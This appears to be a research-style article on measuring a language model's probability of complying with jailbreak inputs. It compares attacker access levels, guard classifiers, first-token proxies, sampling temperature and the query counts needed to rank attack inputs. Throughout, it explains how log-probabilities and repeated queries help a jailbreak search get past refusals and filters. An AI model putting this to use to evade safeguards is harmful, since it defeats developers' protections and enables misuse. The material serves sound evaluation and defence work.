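# What attackers know about a model's refusal probabilities: log-probabilities, surrogate classifiers and the realism of black-box jailbreak tests

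## Refusals, black-box access and the levels of attacker knowledge

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. People who want to misuse a model look for jailbreaks, and so do developers and outside testers who want to know how well its protections hold. Most automated searches work by trial and error. The searcher sends an input to the target model (the language model plus any filters around it), reads the response, changes the input and tries again. How much the searcher learns from each attempt depends on the interface. Some interfaces return numbers from which the searcher can estimate how close the model came to complying, while others return only a refusal. Researchers call both kinds of test "black-box" because the tester cannot look inside the model.

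### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15, with the remainder spread over other words. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw was "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

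Underneath, the network computes a raw score z for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Interfaces that expose these numbers usually give them as logarithms, called log-probabilities or "logprobs". The closer a logprob is to zero, the more likely the token. The logprob of "all" is about −0.82, and the logprob of "the" after it is about −0.26. Their sum is −1.08, so the probability of the pair is roughly 0.34.

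Because the software samples tokens at random, a model can refuse a request on one run and comply with the identical request on the next. Each input therefore has an acceptance probability, which is the chance that the target model complies with it on any given run.

Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has learned to predict text, because predicting text doesn't by itself teach refusal. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual order. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and the model may pick up toxic material along the way. In the next stage, preference learning, people score or rank responses, and further training shifts the model toward the ones they preferred. The preference data reward helpfulness, honesty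 and harmlessness, which includes refusing instructions that could hurt someone. The AI company Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. Some crowdworkers picked the most helpful and honest response, while others tried to provoke harmful responses and ranked the worst of them.

After this training, a harmful request makes the tokens of a refusal likely and the tokens of a compliant answer unlikely. In *TASO*, a paper on a jailbreak method, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) treat the opening tokens as a strong sign of what follows, since a response that starts with "Sorry" usually declines. But softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the compliant opening keeps some probability, however small. The training also leaves gaps. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that no preference dataset can cover everything in the pre-training text, and that helpfulness and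 harmlessness conflict on some requests. A jailbreak search looks for inputs in those gaps.

Many deployed systems also have a guard classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it classes as harmful. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Anthropic put layered safeguards around Opus 4 and OpenAI put them around GPT-5, at the time their newest models. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build such a system. The language model starts writing its response while the defence examines the request, and the system holds the response back until the defence has decided. If the defence blocks the request, the system discards the response and shows a refusal instead.

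Unless the interface marks the difference, a user who sees a refusal can't tell whether it came from the language model or a separate classifier. The difference is large for an attacker who reads token probabilities, because these come from the language model and contain no direct information about the classifier's decision. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the automated attack dealt only with the guard classifiers, and testers used a basic jailbreak that people had found to get past the main model's own refusals. The two layers are not fully independent, however. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that detection systems may fail together with the models they monitor.

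### What counts as a successful attack

NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. A query is one input that the attacker sends to the target, and query access is the ability to send queries. An attack can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. For example, Wang and colleagues show responses that open agreeably and then drift into text unrelated to the request.

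Someone or something therefore has to grade the response. This is the judge, and it can be a person, a rule or another model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, write it as an average over N attack inputs:

ASR = (1/N) × Σᵢ Judge(responseᵢ)

The judge returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for anything else, so 40 successes on 200 requests give an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. When a guard classifier screens the input, Yin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guard lets the input through and the judge labels the response harmful. An attack that gets past the guard but is refused by the language model therefore scores 0.

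The judge is separate from the target, and its mistakes directly affect the ASR. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a way to detect jailbreaks, assumes in its formal setup that the judge is reliable. This simplifies the problem statement, but in practice a lenient judge can raise the ASR without any change to the target.

### Why "black-box" is too coarse

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. In papers on language models, "white-box" usually means access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, but not necessarily to the training data. With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients, which show how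 small changes to the input would change the output.

Most authors agree about the white-box end of the scale but disagree about whether access to log-probabilities counts as black-box. In *TASO*, the black-box attacker queries an API and receives the log-probabilities of the top tokens, up to 20 with OpenAI's interface. *JULI* (2025) applies the term much more broadly, to attackers who see log-probabilities for anywhere from the five most likely tokens to the top 128,000, nearly the entire vocabulary of the Llama 3 model it attacks. *SelfGrader* limits black-box adversaries to observing text and classes access to logits as white-box.

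Other papers class the same access as grey-box. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) does so for a well-known log-probability attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) does so for attacks that work out a closed model's log-probabilities indirectly. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues behind the UK AISI post, is stricter. It counts classifier scores as a white- or grey-box assumption and calls its own attack fully black-box because the attack uses only whether the classifier flagged each interaction, which is one bit per query.

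A black-box attacker may be able to read 128,000 numbers for each token of a response in one paper, but only a yes or a no in another. The term is also used inconsistently outside jailbreak research. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that test whether a given record was in a model's training data, criticizes some research for calling its attacks black-box when they assume grey-box access.

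Both uses of "black-box" are defensible. NIST treats log-probabilities as a richer form of query access, so on its reading an attacker can receive them and still know nothing about how the model works inside. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access into "blackbox (with logits)", where the attacker gets scores for all tokens, and "blackbox (generation only)". Either convention works if the paper also states what the interface returned.

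### A taxonomy from image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. In those attacks, the attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the model misclassifies it. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed 164 black-box attacks of this kind and sorted them by the assumptions behind each one. All four parts of their taxonomy apply to language models with some adjustment.

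An attacker with interactive query access can try inputs on the target and learn from the results before the final attempt. As an example of an attacker without this access, Suya and colleagues describe a malware author who can't test a program against the victim's detector. An attacker may also be unable to query a language model inside a company's internal software. Public chat services and APIs allow interactive queries, though price, rate caps and account bans can limit them.

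The feedback an attacker receives can vary in detail. An image classifier may return only its chosen class (a "hard label"), confidence scores for the k most likely classes, or scores for all classes. Similarly, an attacker querying a language model may see only whether it accepted or refused (label-only feedback), log-probabilities for the k most likely tokens (top-k feedback), or log-probabilities for the full vocabulary.

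The levels of attacker knowledge used for image classifiers fit language models only loosely. An image classifier's scores apply directly to the decision the attacker wants to change, but no single token in a language model's vocabulary means "refuse", so an attacker with perfect token probabilities still has to infer the acceptance probability from them. The image scheme also has no level for ordinary text output, which gives the attacker more information than a label because it can include partial compliance or a reason for the refusal.

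Suya and colleagues define the quality of the attacker's own data as its overlap with the target's training data, in both inputs and labels. They distinguish between no, partial and complete overlap, and think that no overlap is closest to the situation with real commercial APIs, whose training data are proprietary. For jailbreaks, the relevant data are requests known to have been accepted or refused. An attacker may have the right requests but the wrong outcomes, since one developer's model may answer requests that another's declines.

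The quantity of that data separates attackers who have enough to train a useful model from those who don't. In the jailbreak setting, that model would often be a surrogate classifier, which the attacker can inspect and which predicts whether the target will accept or refuse an input. How much data is enough depends on the fidelity the attacker needs, meaning how often the surrogate's predictions agree with the target's decisions on a stated set of inputs.

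These distinctions give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. They found only one earlier attack designed for top-k access, although they consider this the most likely situation for someone attacking a deployed classifier. In their experiments, a new top-k attack mostly performed worse than one that used only labels. They found no attacks at any level of access for an attacker with plenty of data from the wrong distribution, which is a very common situation.

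### Six levels of access to the target

The feedback part of the taxonomy can be extended to include text output at one end and access to weights at the other. The table is ordered from most access to least.

| Access to the target | What the attacker sees | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All parameters and internal states, and gradients computed from them | White-box |
| All log-probabilities | A number for every token in the vocabulary, at each step of the response | Black-box with logits (Nasr and colleagues); white-box (*SelfGrader*) |
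| Top-k log-probabilities | Numbers for the k likeliest tokens, normally along with the text | Black-box (Wang and colleagues); grey-box (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*) |
| Text | The wording of the response or refusal | Black-box (*SelfGrader*); black-box, generation only (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Accept or refuse only | One bit per query | Fully black-box (Davies and colleagues) |
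| No queries | Nothing before the final attempt | No-box (Tan and colleagues) |

An attacker at one level can generally work out the information available at the levels below. For example, someone with the model's weights can calculate every log-probability, and someone with the output text can usually tell whether it is a refusal.

A single system can also fall in two rows. The language model might return text and log-probabilities while the guard classifier in front of it reveals only one bit, and a test report that lists only the model's row will overstate the attacker's access. The table also leaves out the number of queries, so an attacker who gets ten one-bit answers is in the same row as one who gets ten thousand.

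### The attacker with a related open model

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on private data and offers the result only as a service. An attacker can download the original model but has no access to the fine-tuned weights. Which row describes this attacker?

Papers differ in how they classify attackers who use a surrogate model. *SoK* (2026), a systematization paper on the robustness of language models to jailbreaks, allows black-box attackers to use surrogates. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) classes attacks as "white-box transferable" if they use the gradients of a substitute model to produce inputs for the target. *AESOP* (2026), which covers attacks that overload machine-learning pipelines rather than refusals, calls an attacker grey-box if they have gradients from a surrogate of the same family.

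The cleanest solution is from Tan and colleagues, whose comparison of attack methods has separate columns for access to the target and access to a source model, the model on which the attacker develops the inputs. In the case they study, the attacker can't query the target but has full access to its parent, so the entries are "no-box" and "white-box". The row in the table above likewise depends only on access to the target. An attacker who can't query the target belongs in the bottom row, and one with a chat window belongs in the text row. The downloaded model goes on a separate line as a proxy model, a whole language model that stands in for the target because its weights are available.

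Suya and colleagues handle pretrained models similarly, as an addition to their four main parts. They count an attacker who brings only a downloaded model as having no initial data, but base the quality rating on the data used to train that model. That seems right for fine-tuning, where the attacker has never seen the pre-training text but benefits because the target model derives from it.

A model from the "same family" as the target can be its actual parent or only a sibling from the same developer. Tan and colleagues found that attack inputs transferred significantly better from a model's own parent than from unrelated models, but they assume that the attacker knows which model is the parent, which a company need not disclose. Downloading the parent also doesn't reveal any guard classifier the company has added, because the guard was never part of the parent's weights.

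## What "the probability of acceptance" means

Whatever an interface returns, the attacker wants to know how often the target model would comply with each input. Researchers rarely compute that probability directly. They usually measure something easier to compute, such as the probability that the response opens with "Sure", which can differ greatly from the probability that the model complies.

### A sum over every possible response

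Take an input x and a possible response y. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Now suppose a judge reads every possible response and returns C(x, y) = 1 if the response complies with the request and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance probability is the total probability of the responses that the judge marks 1:

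A(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · C(x, y)

The same formula goes by other names. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled output shows some chosen behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it "query-risk" and uses a judge that looks for harm rather than compliance. The judge is part of the definition, so a stricter judge gives a lower acceptance probability for the same model and input. Angell and colleagues also found that even innocent rewrites of a query could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

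Nobody can compute the sum by listing every response, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about two quadrillion three-token openings. The obvious alternative is to send the same input n times and calculate the share of responses that comply. The standard error of that estimate is √(A(1−A)/n), so if A is 0.124, an estimate from 100 samples will typically be off by about three percentage points. With an A of 0.0001, 100 samples will almost always contain no compliant responses.

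For these rare cases, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered, less safe version of the model and weight each one to correct for the alteration. A response that the altered model produces ten times as often as the original gets a weight of one tenth. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But altering the model this way means changing its internal activations, which requires the weights, so the method suits developers better than black-box attackers.

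### A worked example

The sum is easier to follow with the responses grouped by their first token. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, split the probability of refusal this way, and the same split works for acceptance:

A(x) = Σ_v p(v | x) · A(x, v)

Here v is the first token and A(x, v) is the chance that the response complies, given that it starts with v. The numbers below are invented.

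| First token | Probability of the token | Compliance after it | Contribution to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.70 | 10% | 0.070 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0% | 0.000 |
| "Okay" | 0.05 | 40% | 0.020 |
| "Here" | 0.03 | 80% | 0.024 |
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 50% | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.124 |

The model accepts this input 12.4% of the time, about six times the probability that its response starts with "Sure". More than half of the accepted responses start with "I", which looks like the beginning of a refusal, and only 8% start with "Sure".

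The probability of "Sure" can rise while the probability of acceptance falls, which is a problem even for an attacker who doesn't mind that the level is wrong as long as the two move together. Suppose the attacker edits the input so that the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and that of "I" falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If nothing else changes, the probability of acceptance rises by only about a third, from 0.124 to 0.164, although the probability of "Sure" rises sixfold. If the edit also makes the model more likely to change course after "Sure", so that only 10% of those responses comply, the probability of acceptance falls from 0.124 to 0.116.

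### First tokens and stock phrases

Researchers use the first token because reading its probability takes only one pass through the model, while judging a response requires generating it first. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, test many small changes to a model's internal state and need a quick way to measure each one's effect. They compare the whole first-token distribution before and after a change, rather than the probability of one word, and report that this works well in practice.

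*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower version, the probability of a token that can open a refusal, such as "I". In the worked example, this would put the probability of refusal at 0.70, when the true probability of non-compliance is 0.876. It would also count every compliant response that starts with "I" as a refusal.

Even a longer phrase can account for most refusals and still be a mediocre guide to which prompts a model will refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. This proxy covered about 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 responses, but its AUROC was only 0.764. This means the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50%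 for a coin toss.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) comes closer to the formal definition by adding up the probabilities of a list of refusal strings. The sum misses refusals worded differently. It can also overcount, because the list includes "No,", which can begin a helpful answer.

Affirmative openings have the same weakness. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) gives an example from an attack on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The model begins with "Sure", restates the request as if about to fulfil it, and then declines in the next sentence.

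### The likelihood of one fixed sentence

Many automated attacks target a whole sentence instead of a single token. The researcher writes an agreeable opening for the forbidden answer in advance, then runs a search for inputs that make the model likely to produce it. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the probability of this sentence with a judge's average score over everything the model might write, which is the quantity an attacker cares about.

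The target opening can be unlikely even when the model is very likely to comply, because there are many ways to phrase a compliant answer. If the model gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.35. The opening can also be likely when the full response is harmless. Geisler and colleagues show an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, after which the model completed the response harmlessly. When they changed only the search objective, to an estimate of the probability of harm, the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B roughly doubled. These were white-box attacks, but the result suggests that some of the model's apparent robustness came from optimizing the wrong quantity in the search.

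Jones and colleagues had to choose between several such measures when they studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The probability of one specific harmful output takes a single pass to compute, but may not reflect how likely the model is to say something useful. The probability of a key word within that output takes equally little computation and is higher, but it assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's response. Sampling many responses and checking each one comes closest to measuring what they wanted to know, but takes the most computation. They used the first two measures for most of their experiments.

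The probability of acceptance depends heavily on who writes the beginning of the response. In the worked example, the model complies 12.4% of the time from a blank start but 80% of the time once the response has begun with "Here". Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that a model can refuse almost every time from an empty response and still be unlikely to recover from a compliant opening. Anyone reporting an acceptance probability should therefore state what text, if any, the response started from.

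### A guard's score and the source of a refusal

A guard classifier's score estimates how harmful a text is, but it doesn't predict what the language model will do. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which the model's internal state correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. In all of those cases, a perfect detector of harmful requests would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

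Winninger used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard classifier, to check a set of harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts. It classified 91% of the English prompts and about 82% of the multilingual ones correctly. These figures measure how often the guard agreed with the prompts' labels, not how often any model would answer the prompts.

In a filtered system, the guard's decisions enter the formula as extra factors:

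A(x) = I(x) · Σ_y p(y | x) · O(x, y) · C(x, y)

I(x) is 1 if the input filter lets the request through and 0 if the filter blocks it. O(x, y) is defined the same way for the output filter and the response. If the input filter blocks the request, the probability of acceptance is zero whatever the language model's token probabilities are.

Suppose the input filter passes the request from the worked example, and the output filter catches three quarters of the compliant responses. Acceptance drops from 0.124 to 0.031. If all other runs end in a refusal, the user sees one 96.9% of the time. The language model itself declines in 87.6% of runs, and in another 9.3% it complies but the filter replaces its answer. Another system might have an input filter that blocks this request on every run, before the language model produces anything. A user who sees one refusal can't tell these cases apart.

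The wording of the response may not help either. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes defences that detect a harmful response after the model has written it and turn it into a benign one. The rewritten response could read like a polite answer from the model itself.

### Compliance is not the same as harm

The probability of acceptance also differs from the probability that the output is harmful. In Winninger's example, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, agrees to help with a bank hack but supplies a script that does nothing. This should count as a successful attack in a test of refusal but as a failed one in a test of safety. Winninger found no consensus on this in related work, and the study's two AI judges agreed only 84% of the time, even though they worked from the same idea of success.

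If half of the accepted responses in the worked example were useless in this way, the probability of harm would be 0.062 instead of 0.124. The gap should be widest for weak models, which often agree to tasks they can't do. It probably narrows as models become more capable, since a capable model that complies usually gives a useful answer.

Geisler and colleagues' formula gives the true probability of harm only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are harmful.

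### Partial refusals

The formal definition sorts every response into compliant or not, but "not compliant" doesn't always mean "refused". A model can answer half of the question, change the subject, give a vague overview or produce nonsense. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* labels responses with four types of refusal and five types of compliance, and "correction" appears on both lists.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave Llama 3.1 8B each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, under different random seeds and temperatures. A larger Llama model classed 83.1% of the responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial (limited information with caveats or warnings) and 5.9% as compliance. The average acceptance rate is therefore 16.8% if a tester counts partial responses as accepted, and 5.9% if not.

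Whether partial refusals count can also reverse a comparison between models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, asked several models harmless-looking questions derived from 600 harmful goals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused outright in 1.80% of cases and partially in 19.23%. DeepSeek's chat model refused outright in 11.07% and partially in 4.97%. DeepSeek's model is more cautious if only outright refusals count, but including partial refusals raises GPT-5.2's total to 21.03%, against 16.04% for DeepSeek's model. Liao and colleagues warn that partial refusals can still contain fragments useful to an attacker who combines them.

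Some responses sound like refusals but contain useful help. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks and then gave it 250 safe prompts. The model refused one flatly and 169 indirectly. Some of the indirect refusals included useful content. In one, the model said that terminating a Python process was inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it. Software that searches for refusal phrases could easily misclassify such a response. Long and colleagues use this kind of search and count any response without a listed phrase as compliant.

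An attacker with label-only feedback faces the same problem, because someone or something has to label partial answers. If the attacker reads the text and assigns the label, a useful fragment can count as progress. If a guard classifier assigns it, the label reflects only whether the guard blocked the text.

### Temperature zero

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The software divides each logit by the temperature T before applying softmax:

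p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the model samples from its own probabilities. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In the limit, which researchers call greedy decoding, the model writes the same response every time, so the acceptance probability of any input is either 0 or 1. In the worked example, the response would always start with "I" and would probably be a refusal, so a tester would record 0 for an input that the model accepts 12.4% of the time at T = 1.

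Angell and colleagues measured how much a test with greedy decoding can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

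The larger figures don't mean that the models were likely to comply on any given run. An input with an acceptance probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries. Still, many requests that seem certain to be refused have a small chance of acceptance, and an attacker who can repeat a query cheaply may eventually succeed.

Results at temperature zero aren't perfectly repeatable. When Larsen ran each prompt with five random seeds, the verdict varied for 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. At temperature 1, the verdict varied for 12–24% of prompts. But a higher temperature doesn't always raise acceptance. The lowest compliance rate in Larsen's comparison, 3.0%, came at temperature 1, possibly because more of the responses were incoherent. Since acceptance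 can change with temperature, an acceptance probability should be reported with the temperature used.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which is a serious problem for any first-token measure. Winninger reports that Qwen 3, a family of open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba, starts its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it goes on to refuse. Matching the first few words worked fairly well for older models such as Llama 2, which refused with predictable openings. Winninger writes that simple rules can't detect a refusal by Qwen 3 within the first thousand tokens.

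The formula shows why. If the first token is "Okay" with a probability close to 1 for every input, then A(x) is almost exactly A(x, "Okay"). Almost all the differences in A(x) between inputs then come from later tokens, and the first token's probability contains almost no information about them. An attacker who tried to raise the probability of "Okay" would have little room to do so, because it is already close to 1.

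Winninger's evidence is an observation about one model family, illustrated with a sample response, not a count over many prompts. But Winninger did have to work around the problem by switching off the models' reasoning mode to reproduce an earlier method that relies on the first token being "I", "As" or "Sure".

A natural fix is to skip the reasoning and read the first token of the final answer. That token is probably more informative, but its probability depends on the particular chain of thought that came before it. To get the acceptance probability, one has to average over all the chains r that the model might have written:

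A(x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · A(x, r)

The text a model generates could lead it to comply on one run and refuse on the next, even if the first token has high probability both times. Estimating the average over runs requires generating many long responses, which removes most of the computational saving from checking only the first token.

### Asking the model to choose

Long and colleagues tried to get a refusal probability without generating a full answer. They show the model a request and ask whether it would comply or refuse, with the two choices as numbered options. They read the probabilities of the two option tokens. Because models can favour one option label over another, they ask again with the options swapped and average the results.

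They warn that the method has not been validated as a measure of the model's real preferences or refusal probabilities. They compared it with generated responses on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images and text. Across different defences, the rank correlation between the success rates in the two settings was 0.59, or 0.64 after they raised the refusal threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The model also tended to refuse more often when asked to choose than when it answered, and adding defences widened the gap. This is moderate evidence that the method can rank defences, but much weaker evidence that it can rank individual inputs, as a jailbreak search must.

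How often a model refuses can also depend on the question's format, which is a further reason for caution. Epifantsev and colleagues posed questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended runs. The instruction to answer with a letter was the main cause. When the researchers disabled the ten parts of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a refusal token rose from under 1% to about 5%.

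A forced choice increased refusals in Long and colleagues' study and nearly eliminated them in the other, probably because their forced choice included refusal as an option, while the other study's multiple-choice questions offered only answers.

### Scoring a fixed set of responses

Akhondzadeh and colleagues assemble a bank of refusals and compliant answers. Instead of generating responses, they compute the probability a model assigns to each text as a response to a plain harmful request. The score is the average log-probability per token, over at most the first 16 tokens, minus the same average for the base model. The base model already refuses many harmful requests but hasn't had the extra training against jailbreaks. A score of +1 means that each token is, on average, about 2.7 times as likely as under the base model. Every model gets the same texts, so random sampling can't cause differences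 between models.

The method can distinguish a model that has learned to refuse in general from one that has learned to repeat a single refusal. One version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained with an earlier defence called DAT, gave the same response to harmful requests in 99.66% of 100,000 samples. That stock refusal scored +4.03, while generic refusals scored −45.5 and compliant answers −105.8. In a version trained with the researchers' own training method, the score for generic refusals rose by 0.75 and the score for compliant answers fell by 0.83.

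These scores are shifts from a starting point and can't be converted into an acceptance probability. A response may change direction after the sixteen tokens end, and a model can comply in words that aren't in the bank. The DAT result also shows that a fixed list of refusals can mislead. That model almost always refused plain harmful requests, but its refusal probability would have appeared to collapse if the list had contained only generic refusals.

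## How much one query tells the attacker

An attacker whose input is refused wants to know whether it was hopeless or nearly worked. Suppose the target model starts its response with "Sure" 0.01% of the time for version A of a request and 0.02% of the time for version B. For simplicity, assume the model complies whenever it starts with "Sure" and refuses otherwise, so these are also the acceptance probabilities. B is twice as likely to work as A, but the model will almost certainly refuse both. The table shows what the attacker learns from sending each version once.

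| Feedback | Version A | Version B | What the attacker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All log-probabilities | "Sure" at −9.21 | "Sure" at −8.52 | B is twice as likely to succeed |
| Top-k log-probabilities | "Sure" at −9.21, if it makes the list | "Sure" at −8.52, if it makes the list | The same, or nothing if "Sure" is on neither list |
| Text | A refusal | A refusal | Nothing, unless the wording differs in a useful way |
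| Accept or refuse only | Refusal | Refusal | Almost nothing |

A log-probability tells the attacker how likely an event was, even if it didn't happen. One query is enough to read a probability, whether it is one in 10,000 or one half. With only text or labels, the attacker has to keep querying until the event occurs.

A truncated list gives the attacker the same information as long as it includes the relevant token. If the token is missing, the attacker learns only an upper limit on its probability, because it can't be more likely than the last token listed. The token's probability can then differ a thousandfold between two inputs without the attacker seeing any difference.

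The text of a refusal helps an attacker only when refusals vary, and safety training often produces stock refusals. Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering Away from Refusal* that this is the weak point of attacks that use a second language model to read the target's responses and revise the input. If every response is the same sentence, the responses don't show which revision came closer to succeeding.

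A label carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It usually carries far less, because the attacker can already guess that the model will refuse. Suppose the attacker knows that an input's acceptance probability is either 1% or 2% and thinks both equally likely. Finding out which is correct takes one bit, and a single label supplies about 0.0012 bits on average.

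Whole models can also look alike even when their probabilities differ. Angell and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to the same share of requests. When they drew 10,000 samples per request, Qwen gave at least one harmful response to 63.9% of the requests, about ten percentage points less than Llama.

### Ranking two inputs by sampling

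An attacker without log-probabilities can send each input many times and compare the shares of accepted responses. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare the rate of some event in two groups of patients. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the size of each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

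Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists values of 1.96 and 0.842, which make the first factor about 7.85.

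For acceptance probabilities of 1% and 2%, the term in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. Dividing the first by the second gives 295, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,300 queries for each input.

| Acceptance probabilities | Queries per input |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
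| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 |

The last row shows the pair from the start of this section. The attacker ranked them with two queries using full log-probabilities, but would need about 470,000 using labels.

When acceptance probabilities are small, detecting that one input is twice as likely to be accepted as another takes about 23.5/p queries per input, where p is the smaller probability. The attacker therefore needs about 24 acceptances of the weaker input and 47 of the stronger one, however small p is, because refusals add very little information.

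Small improvements take many queries to detect, even when acceptance is common. In the worked example from the previous section, an edit raised acceptance from 12.4% to 16.4%. Confirming that increase by sampling would take about 1,200 queries per input.

An attacker may not need evidence as strong as a medical trial requires, because keeping the wrong input wastes some queries but the attacker can recover later. But a search compares many candidates, and most edits don't help. Testing 100 useless edits at a 5% significance level would flag about five as different, and roughly half of those would look like improvements.

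Ranking inputs by sampling takes more queries than getting one of them accepted. An input with an acceptance probability of 1% succeeds after 100 queries on average, while finding out whether another version is twice as good takes 2,300. An attacker who wants one answer to one request would therefore do better to keep sending the same input. Ranking is useful to an attacker who wants an input that works reliably or on many different requests, and in tests that allow only one final attempt per request.

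### Cheaper estimates for those with the weights

Some statistical methods can estimate the probability of rare events with fewer samples, but they mostly require access that a black-box attacker lacks. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that plain sampling needs about a million samples to reliably measure a probability near one in 100,000. Nearly all of those samples would be ordinary responses that provide little information about the rare one.

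Their alternative pauses a batch of responses partway through, makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading toward the rare behaviour, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weight of each partial response so that the total for each group stays the same. The final estimate is therefore correct on average, even if the predictions about which responses were promising were poor. To make good predictions, however, Liu and colleagues read the model's internal representations, which are available to a developer but not to an API customer. The importance sampling used by Angell and colleagues also requires this access.

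### What a run of refusals rules out

Suppose a tester sends an input n times and gets only refusals. The observed acceptance rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work through the same problem for small medical studies in which no patient has a side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives the 95% upper bound:

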